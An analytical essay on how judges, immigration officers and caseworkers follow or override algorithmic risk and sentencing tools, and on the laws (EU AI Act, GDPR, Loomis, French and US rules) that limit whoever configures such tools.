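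The tool's design could explain some of the lenient overrides. It recommended detention for everyone with the highest score for new arrests, even people charged with a misdemeanour. A judge who releases a shoplifter with a long record may accept the prediction of a new arrest and still think jail is too harsh for shoplifting.

Judges might also reject advice because they have information about the defendant that the tool lacks. But Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges made worse decisions than the tool would have at the same release rate, while the other 10% made better ones. Both groups overrode the tool about equally often, so a high override rate isn't evidence of good or bad judgement.

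### Judges who ignored a tool and judges who used one as cover

Some judges reject a recommendation without noticing it. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 Pennsylvania judges about a sentencing tool that the state introduced in 2020. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had removed the risk score from what judges saw. For low- and high-risk defendants, the sentencing form showed only the words "Additional Information", which meant the judge should consider ordering a background report. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it changing a decision. One judge could not believe that the county was using it and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. The commission's analysis found no change in how often judges ordered reports.

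Distrust of algorithms was a secondary reason. Judges had settled habits for handling these reports, and nearly half of them found the contents unhelpful. A report could take 60 days or more, and the defendant might have to wait in jail. The commission's training also coincided with the start of the pandemic. Even judges who championed other risk tools saw little value in this one.

Several of these judges didn't know what the commission was recommending, so they can't have been defending their independence against it. Their independence matters here because nobody was checking whether they had read the form. An agency can check, but it doesn't always. ICE officers skipped their tool's assessment for a third of the people they detained.

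It is also hard to tell whether a recommendation influenced a judge who appears to follow it. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they cited scores that supported their decisions and dismissed scores that did not. One admitted citing a score to justify a release that the victim opposed. Another described rejecting a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack. Months later, Esthappan watched the same judge interrupt a public defender who was relying on his client's low score. She ordered the client detained because he had carried a gun with an extended magazine.

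In a national survey that Esthappan cites, 79% of judges said they always or often decided in line with their tool. Their decisions could have matched the tool even if it had no influence on them. Goh and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in New York, where judges may have released most people charged with misdemeanours without considering the tool.

### Job security and elections

Life tenure can't explain much of the table, because almost all state judges in the United States must seek re-election or reappointment. Kentucky elects its trial judges. Virginia's legislature appoints them for eight-year terms, and it wanted more offenders diverted from prison. The judges still rejected 57% of the recommendations for diversion, so the power to reappoint judges every eight years may have little effect if nobody uses it to enforce the policy.

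New Jersey is a more encouraging example for reformers. Its governor appoints the judges, and two successive governors supported a bail reform that included a risk assessment tool. Jail populations fell steeply. Stevenson and Doleac think the judges' different incentives may have helped, but the reform was broad, so it is unclear how much the method of appointment mattered.

Kentucky's judges received a strong recommendation from the legislature but faced no comparable pressure to keep following it. If they had always followed it, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, but the actual rise was small and soon disappeared. Stevenson's 2018 evaluation, which Esthappan cites, found that judges' use of the tool rose sharply, then fell just as sharply while administrators' support for it waned. Judges seem to have returned to their old habits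 once administrators stopped pressing for change. An agency head could have kept up the pressure more easily.

Elections provide better evidence that job security matters, because researchers can compare the same judges at different times. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election in competitive partisan races were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct by released defendants changed little. Elections also bring more publicity and more serious consequences for mistakes, so this result can't isolate the effect of fearing the loss of office.

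Independence allows judges to reject advice, but many choose to follow it, and judges who work under the same law can differ greatly in how often they do. In New York, judges followed advice to release people charged with nonviolent felonies 72% of the time in the Bronx, but only 39–43% of the time in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found that 15% of judges followed release advice less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. Area, age and previous occupation helped to predict which judges would follow it, but half of the variation remained unexplained.

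The link with previous occupation also raises the possibility that some of the gap between ICE and the courts comes from who takes each job. People who choose a career in immigration enforcement may favour detention whoever supervises them, and Koulish and Calvo point to ICE agents' political preferences as an influence on their decisions.

### Superiors and written reasons

An ICE officer who expects her supervisor to reverse a release has little reason to order one. But supervisors also reviewed decisions to detain people against the tool's advice, and officers still made those decisions well over half the time.

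The explanation based on the duty to give reasons has the same weakness. ICE supervisors had to justify overrides in either direction, while judges in Virginia and Kentucky had to explain little or nothing. If having to write a justification were enough to make officials follow recommendations, ICE would have had few overrides of either kind.

Reviewing officials' decisions and requiring written reasons seems to push officials toward what their superiors want, which may not be what the tool recommends. In an ICE office whose local policy was stricter than the tool's recommendations, an officer who rejected a recommendation to release someone could be doing what her superiors wanted.

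Supervision through software can also provoke resistance. Pruss cites research by Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin, who found that police and court staff resisted algorithms most strongly when managers could use the software to monitor their work. Some stalled, and others manipulated the data to make it useless. ICE supervisors had less reason to worry about resistance because they decided each case themselves.

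### Blame, publicity and workload

Judges' fears about releasing the wrong person should make them more willing to follow advice to detain, so those fears can't explain why judges reject it more often than ICE officers, who make their decisions out of public view. Esthappan's judges worried that someone they released would hurt a person, and judges in one county spoke of a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid appearing in it the next day. Judges faced no political consequences for harsh decisions that went against a low score.

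Workload probably also makes judges more likely to accept the tool's recommendations. Court staff told Esthappan that hearings most often lasted about five minutes, and one judge said that when he had no time to read a file, he went straight to the tool's number.

Fear of blame helps explain why both judges and ICE officers reject so much advice to release people. As Albright argues, a recommendation can reduce the blame an official faces for a bad release, but evidently not always by enough to overcome that fear. In the mid-Atlantic city, many judges became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

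New York's figures also fit this account. Judges rejected 17% of recommendations to release people charged with misdemeanours and 70% of those for people charged with violent felonies, although people charged with violent felonies are no less likely to return to court. State law does not let judges set bail because of a perceived danger to the public. Some may do so anyway, out of concern for possible victims or fear for their own reputations, but the data can't show which.

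### Chinese judges as a test case

Chinese judges hold judicial office but depend on court leaders for their evaluations and promotion. They should resist advice as American judges do if judicial office by itself leads people to resist, but comply more like ICE officers if dependence on superiors leads people to comply.

The limited evidence favours the second view, but it doesn't show how often judges override advice from their own court's system. The accounts by Luo and Fan suggest that judges comply to avoid trouble with court leaders. But some courts in Jiangxi made little use of their software, so a hierarchy doesn't guarantee compliance.

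The nearest available figure comes from Shanghai, where judges rejected about 24% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support. ICE officers rejected advice to detain far less often. But prosecutors do not control judges' promotions, so a judge could reject their recommendations without defying her own superiors. The figure is therefore compatible with the idea that officials in a hierarchy follow their superiors more than the software.

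Chinese courts could test the effect of supervision. A high court could use the same software and threshold for deviation alerts in every court, and randomly choose the courts where leaders also see the alerts. If judges changed their draft sentences more often in those courts, the difference would measure how much supervision affects people who hold the same office.

### How far independence explains the gap

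No study has assigned the same tool to independent and dependent officials who make the same decision. The tools in the table predict different things, and detention for deportation has different consequences from detention for trial. The law also directs judges in the mid-Atlantic city to release most defendants, so a judge there who rejects advice to detain may be following the law more than asserting her independence.

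Judges' independence probably explains much of their willingness to release people against a tool's advice. Judges are less willing to do so just before an election, and pretrial officers who need a supervisor's approval rarely do so with the same tool. Independence explains little about why officials reject advice to release people, since ICE officers rejected such advice at least as readily as most of the judges.

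If the body that configures the tool wants more detention, it can therefore rely on officials' fear of blame, and in an agency it can also use supervisors to discourage most of the remaining dissent. If it wants more releases, it has to overcome that fear, and putting the tool in an agency won't help much unless the supervisors also want more releases.

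## When is central control over officials' decisions justified?

People who want tighter control over judges and caseworkers usually cite equal treatment, accuracy, democratic accountability, or protection against corruption and local pressure. Each can be a good reason to use a decision aid to steer officials. But an aid can advance one of these aims and set back another, for instance by making criminal sentences more consistent but less accurate.

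### Equal treatment

Two people who commit the same crime in the same circumstances should get the same sentence, whichever judge hears the case. If judges' sentences for similar cases differ a lot, and a shared recommendation would reduce the differences, that is an argument for giving judges one.

Court records can't easily show how much judges differ, because no two real cases are identical. Uhl and Pickett (2025), in *Noise in judicial decision-making*, avoided this problem by using an early-career judicial exam in Poland, in which 232 candidates each read the same court file of more than 100 pages and had six and a half hours to write a sentencing judgment. The result affected their careers, so they had a much stronger reason to read carefully than judges answering a short survey about a hypothetical crime.

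According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, where Uhl is a doctoral student, 54% of candidates gave the offender a suspended prison sentence, 30% chose community service, 9% sent him to prison and 5% imposed a fine. Two candidates picked at random would therefore have chosen different kinds of punishment about 61% of the time. Those who chose the same kind often disagreed on the amount. For the same theft, some would have dropped the proceedings or imposed a fine equal to the price of six Big Macs, while others would have given four months in prison.

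Experienced judges may differ less, because they see their colleagues' sentences and read appeal rulings, but they still differ. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, defendants were assigned to bail judges almost at random, yet judges' release rates ranged from just above 70% to over 95%. Sampling error explains some of that range, but probably not most of it.

Changing the statute may not be enough to reduce sentencing disparities between courts. Poland's 2015 criminal law reform was meant to do so, but *A failed attempt to radically reduce inter-court sentencing disparities by legislation* (Mamak et al., 2022) concludes that it did not succeed. Giving judges a recommendation in every case might reduce disparities more.

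The main objection is that uniform decisions can all be wrong in the same way, because inconsistency and bias are separate kinds of error. Simple Justice's *the sound of uniqueness* (2021), a law blog post, discusses a company where some recruiters favour men and others favour women. The company's hiring could be unbiased overall, but it would still make many bad choices. If all its recruiters favoured men, its decisions would be more consistent but no better.

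A standard formula combines the two kinds of error:

average squared error = (average error)² + (standard deviation)²

Suppose the right sentence for a crime is 12 months. Judges average 12 months with a standard deviation of 4, so their average squared error (squared bias plus variance) is 0 + 16 = 16. A decision aid reduces the standard deviation to 1 but moves the average to 16 months. The error is now 16 + 1 = 17, which is slightly worse, although judges treat defendants much more equally. By this measure, the aid improves sentences only if it moves the average by less than about 3.9 months.

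The formula treats a sentence that is too short as being as bad as one that is too long, which many people would reject. It also leaves out a practical advantage of disagreement among judges, which is that a defence lawyer can point to other judges' sentences when one judge is unusually harsh. The lawyer would have no such comparison if every judge were too harsh by the same amount.

### Accuracy

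An official who overrides a tool may have information that the tool lacks, or she may be making a mistake that following the tool would have prevented. If most overrides are mistakes, stricter control would improve decisions.

Bail is a good place to test this because the aim is narrow. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. But a researcher can't simply compare judges' misconduct rates, since a judge who releases fewer people may have less misconduct among them just because she is stricter. Nor can anyone observe what detained defendants would have done. Angelova and colleagues dealt with both problems in these steps:

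1. Measure a judge's release rate and the share of her released defendants who commit misconduct. Suppose she releases 83%.
2. Find the risk-score cutoff at which the algorithm would also release 83% of defendants.
3. Estimate how many people below that cutoff would commit misconduct if judges released them all. To do this, the researchers plotted judges' misconduct rates against their release rates for this group and extended the line to a release rate of 100%.
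4. Subtract the algorithm's estimated misconduct rate from the judge's.

A judge who overrides the algorithm only because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers still ranks defendants in the same order as it does, so her difference is zero. A positive difference means she is worse than the algorithm at telling risky defendants from safe ones.

On average, judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. An estimated 69% did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants, but the standard error is 14 percentage points, so the true share could be much lower.

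The study also implies that judges were detaining people who were safer than the ones they released. Among released defendants, 15.9% committed misconduct, and an estimated 14.7% of all defendants would have done so if judges had released everyone. Since judges released 83%, the rate among detained defendants would have been about 9%. That figure is very sensitive to error in the 14.7% estimate. If the estimate were one standard error higher, the detained defendants' rate would be about 15%, nearly the same as the released defendants' rate.

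### What the better judges did

Ten per cent of the 62 judges is about six people, and their success was probably not just luck. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. If a judge's earlier cases predicted a misconduct rate one point worse than the algorithm's, the judge's rate in the later cases was, on average, 0.69 points worse than the algorithm's.

The better judges used the facts in the risk score much as the others did, so the difference seems to lie in how they used other information. The weaker judges were harder on defendants with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, neither of which predicted misconduct very well, and more lenient towards those with aggravating factors, which did predict it. They also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often at the same level of risk, while the better judges made more use of supervision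 and conditions dealing with drugs or alcohol.

The weaker judges also accounted for the rise in detentions that followed a case of serious violence by someone on release. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate did not detectably change. In a survey of 28 judges, the better ones gave less weight to race and more to mental health, substance abuse and money.

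Experience, gender, race, party and a law degree did not predict which judges did better. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but this may be due to chance. The researchers tested eight characteristics, and if the tests were independent, there was about a one in three chance that at least one would look significant by luck.

The estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise for a court to let its best judges override the algorithm freely and hold the others to it. The court could more easily add the useful facts to the algorithm or train judges to look for them. It could also give judges regular feedback on the people they released.

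### Evidence that judges beat the tool

The trial in Dane County is evidence against requiring judges to follow a decision aid. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* found that automatically following the tool's recommendations would have produced more errors than leaving the decision to the judge, both for missed court dates and for new violent crimes. Following the tool would have meant cash bail for more people who would have behaved well without bail.

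The two studies may be compatible, because Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm at the same release rate, while the Dane County study tested the tool's recommendations as they stood. In the Dane County cases where the judge did not see the tool's advice, the tool would have recommended cash bail 36.5% of the time, and the judge imposed it 25.2% of the time. When most people behave well on release, a stricter rule will tend to impose more unnecessary cash bail even if it ranks defendants sensibly, so the threshold needs its own justification.

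The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 75.5% when the judge had, so most of the agreement did not come from the tool.

Other research reviewed in *Man and machine* is also mixed. A bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released defendants with a 75% risk of misconduct at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. In simulations, an algorithm could have reduced misconduct by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. But *Man and machine* points out that arrests and convictions are imperfect measures of reoffending. Many crimes go unreported, and the number recorded depends partly on police resources, so a tool might predict police activity better than it predicts crime.

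The accuracy argument also gets weaker the more a decision depends on something other than prediction. A later arrest can show that a bail judge underestimated a risk, but no later event can show that a thief should have received eight months instead of six.

### When caseworkers use discretion

Caseworkers in St. Louis seem to have used discretion better than most of the bail judges did. In *Discretionary Trees*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023) examined records from 2007 to 2014, when caseworkers placed homeless households without a formal scoring tool. Most of the analysis concerns emergency shelter and transitional housing. Transitional housing is scarcer and offers more support.

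Caseworkers had no official recommendations that they could override, so the researchers worked out the caseworkers' usual rules afterwards. They trained a decision tree, at most four questions deep, to predict each placement, and counted any placement the tree predicted wrongly as a use of discretion.

The caseworkers' exceptions followed patterns that the simple rules missed. Given one household that went to emergency shelter and one that didn't, the short tree could tell 76% of the time which one had gone, while a more complex model could tell 95% of the time. An agency that enforced the simple rules to make decisions more consistent would have overridden decisions that were already fairly consistent.

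Caseworkers made exceptions mostly for less vulnerable households. Those they moved up to transitional housing stood to gain more from it than households picked at random, and those they moved down did not lose significantly more. The gains are estimates from a model that predicts whether a household would need homeless services again, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

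Pokharel's 2026 study looked at when caseworkers in the same system made exceptions. The odds that a caseworker would move a household down to a shelter were about 5% lower for every other household that had left transitional housing in the previous week, which seems sensible because there was more room. The odds of an exception were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. Harder cases may have built up over the weekend. If they didn't, a household's placement depended partly on the day it was processed, which is a reason for more central control.

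The model helps explain why a cap on overrides can do more harm in some agencies than in others. Suppose an official has two cases left and one override. She should use it on the first case only if the gain exceeds what she expects from saving it for the second. In one agency, overriding yields a gain of 10 in half of all cases and nothing in the rest. The expected gain is 5, so she uses the override on the first gain of 10 she sees. In another agency, overriding yields a gain of 2 in 45% of cases, 82 in 5% and nothing in the rest. The expected gain is again 5, but now she should pass over a gain of 2 because the next case might offer 82. Overrides will be rarer in the second agency, and a manager who abolished them because officials hardly used them would lose the few that produce large gains.

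### Democratic accountability

Legal training doesn't tell a judge how to weigh missed court dates against nights in jail. Where judges' release rates range from 70% to 95%, each judge in effect sets her own policy. The democratic argument for central control is that elected representatives should make this choice for everyone, and that voters should be able to remove them if they dislike the choice.

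In its 2011 bail reform, Kentucky's legislature put its recommendation for low- and moderate-risk defendants in a public statute, so voters could read it and a later legislature could repeal it. Albright found that the recommendation made judges more lenient. But the statute did not set the points that determined who was low or moderate risk, so officials could change who received the recommendation without a legislative vote.

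ICE's removal of "release" from its tool also served an elected president's stated policy, but the public did not learn of the change for a year. Voters can't hold a government responsible for a change they don't know about, and those who knew the general policy still didn't know that officers would stop seeing an option the law allowed. The president's election also did not settle whether ICE could replace case-by-case decisions with something close to a general rule.

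A more serious objection to central control over judges is that a defendant needs a judge who can rule against the government in his case, even though a legislature may change the law that the judge applies. Democratic approval doesn't remove that need, since even a popular government can want to convict an innocent person. Kentucky's reform was relatively safe in this respect because it applied the same public rule to everyone, and a judge could depart from it with a few words.

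### Corruption and local pressure

Central control can protect people from officials who answer to local interests. A judge may depend on a local government for money or owe a favour to a local business, while a distant high court may have no stake in the case. Local discretion can also serve a prejudice that the centre is trying to overcome, as it did when Boston housing clerks defeated racial integration.

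China is the main case in which reformers have used court software partly for this kind of purpose. *Fairness and justice through automation in China's smart courts* (Papagianneas and Junius, 2023) describes a serious crisis of credibility in the country's courts in 2012. Courts were weak within the political system, and citizens could not rely on them to enforce their rights. Officials present the smart courts programme as a way to make justice fairer through consistent procedures and closer supervision of judges.

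Papagianneas and Junius cite Sung, who argues that China's internet courts have made it much easier for people to bring a case, especially in e-commerce. They also cite Wang and Tian, who agree that access and speed have improved but worry that software will discourage judges from disagreeing with its recommendations.

Stern, Liebman and colleagues (2021) put more weight on political control. In *Automating Fairness?*, they conclude that the technology strengthens social control and the Communist Party's legitimacy, and may weaken judges' authority. But they reject a simple picture of digital authoritarianism, because the data are incomplete and many of the algorithms are untested. The reforms could even create new gaps in what the state knows about its own officials. For example, if a local court enters the data, its leaders may be able to hide the favours that the centre wants to find.

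Papagianneas and Junius think that much of this criticism misses the programme's purpose by treating the loss of judicial independence as an unfortunate side effect. According to official documents, consistent procedure matters mainly because it supports social stability and the party's legitimacy. On this view, automation makes justice fairer partly because it helps the party-state intervene when it thinks it should.

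This account convincingly explains why the party likes the software, but it doesn't justify the result to a defendant whose case the party cares about. The two sides may also be describing different cases. In an ordinary debt dispute, the party usually has no interest in who wins, so more consistent courts could be fairer. But in a case against a government critic, the same system gives the centre a way to influence the judge. Good evidence that the software has reduced local interference is hard to find, so even the benefit in ordinary cases is plausible but unproven.

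### Conditions for justified control

The four arguments for central control are much stronger when the body that configures the tool has lawful authority, publishes its policy, tests the tool's accuracy and gives officials a usable way to make exceptions.

Authority over a decision aid does not include authority over the decisions made with it. One useful test of a change to the software is whether the body making it could lawfully have ordered the same result in writing. If a court administrator may not tell judges to add two months to every sentence for theft, she should not be able to do it by changing a default in the software. Evidence that judges are inconsistent doesn't give her that power either.

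A published policy has to include the settings that affect decisions, such as thresholds, scoring points and available options, along with the date of each change, because changing these settings can change the law's effect without changing the law itself. Publication matters most for the accountability argument, but it also helps to show whether a centre that claims to protect judges from local pressure is applying pressure of its own. Some secrecy can be reasonable, for instance to protect an upcoming enforcement operation, but that usually justifies only delaying publication.

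The central body that configures a tool should compare it with what officials would decide without it, and check the ranking and the threshold separately. It also has to let officials make some decisions without the tool, so that it can test the tool again later. Angelova and colleagues' method depends on judges who release different shares of defendants, so a central body that made every judge follow the tool would lose the evidence it needs to detect when the tool had become wrong. No later event reveals the right sentence for a defendant, so the central body can show that a sentencing tool makes judges more consistent but not that its sentences are correct. This is a good reason to keep sentencing advice easy for judges to reject.

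Officials can use a route for exceptions only if they can take it in an ordinary working day without risking their careers. Such a route has a drawback, since most of the bail judges made worse decisions when they departed from the algorithm. A sensible compromise is to ask officials for a short reason that names a relevant fact the tool did not consider, whether the override is lenient or harsh. The case for making exceptions easy is strongest where officials often learn such facts and a wrong decision would be hard to undo.

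## Which laws and design rules limit whoever configures the tool?

Few laws impose those conditions on the configuring body. Most rules that courts and lawmakers have written for decision aids apply to the official who uses one, and require her to make the decision herself. These rules do not stop a ministry from halving the threshold of a deviation alert overnight.

### What the EU AI Act covers

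The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating whoever configures the tool. It puts most duties on the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service, and some on the deployer, which uses it. A court that uses sentencing software is a deployer, even if it bought the software, and it is also the provider if it built the software itself.

The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems. The list of these systems annexed to the Act (European Union, 2024) includes tools that help authorities examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, tools that help judges research and interpret facts and law, and tools for assessing whether people qualify for essential public benefits.

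The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the list of high-risk uses to courts. Under the draft, a system is high-risk if it analyses the facts of a case and then picks out precedents, or if it drafts the reasoning of a judgment. A keyword search of past judgments is not high-risk. Every decision aid leaves the final decision to an official, but a provider can't avoid the high-risk label for that reason alone.

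The draft is less strict about software that assigns cases to judges. It treats assignment as an administrative task if the software considers only factors like specialisation, workload and holidays. But a court president who can adjust those criteria could use them to choose who hears a case, which may influence the verdict more than advising the judge would.

The Act also covers only software that infers from its input how to produce an output, and the European Commission notes that some automated decision systems don't do this. Point tables like Kentucky's and hand-written rules like ICE's, which are the easiest tools for a head office to rewrite, would probably fall outside the Act if a European agency used them.

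### The duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, left both duties unchanged.

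These duties bind the body that configures the tool, but they do more to ensure that an official can override it than to protect her from pressure not to. Suppose a benefits tool lets a caseworker reject a recommendation with one click, then requires a page of reasons and emails her manager. The one-click option satisfies the wording of Article 14. She could argue that she lacks the "authority" that Article 26 requires, but it is unclear whether a court would agree.

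The Act also regulates how a tool is built better than how it is later adjusted. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, but changes that the provider planned for in its original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. If a vendor sells software with an adjustable threshold, the ministry that buys it can probably move the threshold without taking on the provider's duties.

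### The exemption for systems that detect deviations

Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act lets a provider exempt a system on the high-risk list if it meets any one of four conditions. Point (c) could apply to deviation alerts. It covers a system whose purpose is to find patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from those patterns. Such a system must not be meant to replace or sway a judgement that a person has already reached, unless someone properly reviews the case. The Act's example is software that looks for inconsistencies in a teacher's past grades.

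The exception for proper review gives such a system a fairly large role, because its findings may then lead to a different decision. The draft guidelines set three limits on that role. The official must complete every step of her assessment before the system compares it with anything. The system may only compare, so it can't work out criteria from earlier decisions and propose a new result. And the review must be meaningful and comprehensive, which means the system should explain the discrepancy as well as flag it.

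Applied to a sentencing court, those limits give roughly these results:

| What the system does | Exempt? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Warns the judge about the sentence she has entered, before she issues the judgment | Probably not | She may still be deciding, and the warning could change the result |
| Gives the same warning and suggests a sentence | No | It proposes a new assessment |
| Reports unusual judgments to the court after she has issued them, with an explanation of each difference | Possibly | It compares completed decisions and leaves the review to people |
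| Ranks judges by how often they deviate, for use in their appraisals | Almost certainly not | It evaluates individual judges |

A provider could dispute the first row by arguing that an alert is exempt under point (b), which covers improvements to completed human work, but the argument is weak. Elsewhere the draft guidelines treat a drafted judgment as completed work, so a tool that checks the draft against the case file and lists factual questions the judge overlooked may qualify for the exemption. The provider might claim that a draft sentence is complete in the same sense. However, the guidelines require a narrow reading of every exemption, and an exempt system must not materially influence the outcome, which a warning does if it makes a judge reconsider a sentence of 16 months.

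An alert sent after a judgment can influence the judge's later decisions. A judge warned about Monday's lenient sentence may give a harsher one on Tuesday, but point (c) protects only the assessment she completed on Monday. An exempt system could therefore shift a court's sentences over a year without changing any judgment it had examined.

The Act's rule on profiling fills part of this gap. A system on the high-risk list that profiles people can never be exempt, and the draft guidelines apply this rule to a tool that evaluates recruiters' personal characteristics while looking for unusual hiring decisions. A court system that scored each judge would probably also count as profiling. A sentencing alert might profile the defendant if it predicts his sentence by evaluating his behaviour or reliability.

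The provider initially decides whether its own system is exempt. It must record its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but still requires registration. National authorities can demand the written assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. Until they reclassify it, Articles 14 and 26 do not apply to a system the provider has deemed exempt. A high court that builds its own alerts would therefore initially decide whether the main legal limits on them apply.

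None of the high-risk rules for these tools is in force yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, confirms that the amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use can escape the rules unless their design changes significantly, but under the draft guidelines, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

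The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission took comments until 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. That version won't be binding, because only the EU Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

### When a score counts as the decision

The Court of Justice has already ruled on a case in which one company produced a score and another acted on it. SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, gave a woman a poor score, and a lender refused her a loan. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, cited trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

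The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender her credit score. The court held that SCHUFA had itself made an automated decision by producing the score, if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no remedy, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell her.

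This ruling applies directly to the body that configures the tool. If caseworkers rely heavily enough on a score supplied by a ministry, the ministry can't avoid responsibility just because a caseworker signs the letter. Privacy International makes a related argument in its complaint about the UK Home Office, that a decision is still automated if the human review is superficial.

Proving heavy reliance may be difficult. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. If caseworkers in a benefits office agree with a tool 95% of the time, a claimant can reasonably argue that they rely on it heavily, but the office can reply that its staff would have reached most of those decisions anyway. The court would then need evidence of how much the tool influenced them. An office could also try to protect itself by encouraging a few more overrides,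 whether or not they improved its decisions.

The GDPR allows a national legislature to authorise automated decisions if it adds suitable safeguards. A separate directive, with a similar rule and exception, covers police and criminal courts. So the ruling restrains an administrator who acts without legislative approval much more than it restrains a government with a majority.

### Warnings and reminders for judges

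The best-known American ruling on sentencing software put almost all the duties on the judge. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report for the sentencing judge included scores from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool that rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when he sent Loomis to prison. The company that sold COMPAS would not reveal how the tool weighted each factor.

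In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the tool. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must explain what else supports the sentence. Reports that contain a score must also carry a written warning to judges that, among other things, the weights are secret, the scores rest on data about groups, and some studies have questioned how the tool classifies minority offenders.

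The ruling required nothing of the company, which could keep the weights secret and change them without telling anyone. Loomis could check whether the report had his criminal record right, but not whether the tool gave that record too much weight. The judge had no way to check this either, though he was warned to be careful about it.

In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on judicial AI that appears to give judges stronger protection. The University of Oxford survey describes it as the principal guidance for the courts. Under the opinion, AI may never replace a judge, and its output is for reference only. Users may choose whether to accept its help and may stop using it at any time.

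The opinion allows courts to use AI output as a reference in supervising judges as well as in deciding cases, and it lists warnings of deviating judgments among the applications courts should develop. It therefore allows a court leader to question a judge about an alert. The judge can ignore the software's prediction, but the opinion gives her no right to keep it from her superiors. The opinion also set goals for every court to use AI by the end of 2025 and for AI to fully support judicial work by 2030.

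Lim and Akdemir (2026) argue in *Same Words, Different Worlds* that "transparency" in China makes a court's work visible to its supervisors, while in the United States, Britain and Australia it lets the parties challenge what happened. The 2022 opinion fits their account of China well. *Loomis* is a poor example of their account of the other three countries, because the defendant had a right to challenge the score but lacked the information he needed to do it.

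### France's ban on profiling judges

France restricted the analysis of judges rather than the advice they receive. A justice reform of March 2019 made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to reuse the identity data of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. Researchers may still compare courts, but they can't publish a list of a court's harshest judges.

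The ban protects judges from litigants who want to choose a favourable judge and from campaigns against judges with unusual records. In the United States, outsiders publish lists of individual immigration judges' asylum rates, which the ban would forbid.

The French ban's weakness is that it mainly binds outsiders. French law generally takes "reuse" to mean use for purposes other than the public task for which an authority produced its documents, so a ministry that compared judges as part of managing the courts might not be breaking the ban. The ministry could then monitor individual judges, while the ban would stop a journalist from showing that the ministry's new software had made some of them harsher. A study like Wu's of Beijing judges would also be legally risky in France, even though it named nobody.

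### Must a US agency announce a change to its tool?

The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires a federal agency to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before the rule takes effect. It exempts general statements of policy, which leave officials free to decide otherwise. An agency can therefore argue that adjusting a decision aid isn't making a rule, because officials may still reject its advice.

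An agency can't always avoid public comment by saying its tool isn't binding, because judges also look at what the agency does in practice. In *McLouth Steel v. Thomas* (1988), the Environmental Protection Agency had used a computer model to help decide which industrial wastes it could stop treating as hazardous. The agency said it was free to depart from the model. A federal appeals court found that the agency had in effect treated the model as binding and should have asked for public comment first.

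Arkansas lost a similar case under state law. In 2016 its human services department began using an algorithm, instead of nurses, to set how many hours of home care disabled people received. Many people's hours were cut sharply. State courts blocked the algorithm because the department had not given proper notice of the change. The lawsuit also exposed coding errors, including one that affected people with cerebral palsy.

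In both cases, the agency had nearly stopped departing from the computer's result. It is harder to call a tool binding when officials reject its advice a quarter of the time, as ICE supervisors once did. The argument against ICE would have been stronger after June 2017, because the tool rarely advised anything but detention and officials almost always accepted that advice. The New York litigation ended in a settlement and didn't resolve whether the software change needed public notice.

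Requiring the full procedure for every update would be a mistake. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) describes how changing a single number in a US air quality standard took three years and drew 700,000 comments. ICE used 19 versions of its tool between 2012 and 2016. If each had required even one year of procedure, the agency would have spent 19 years on them and could not have fixed an obvious error quickly.

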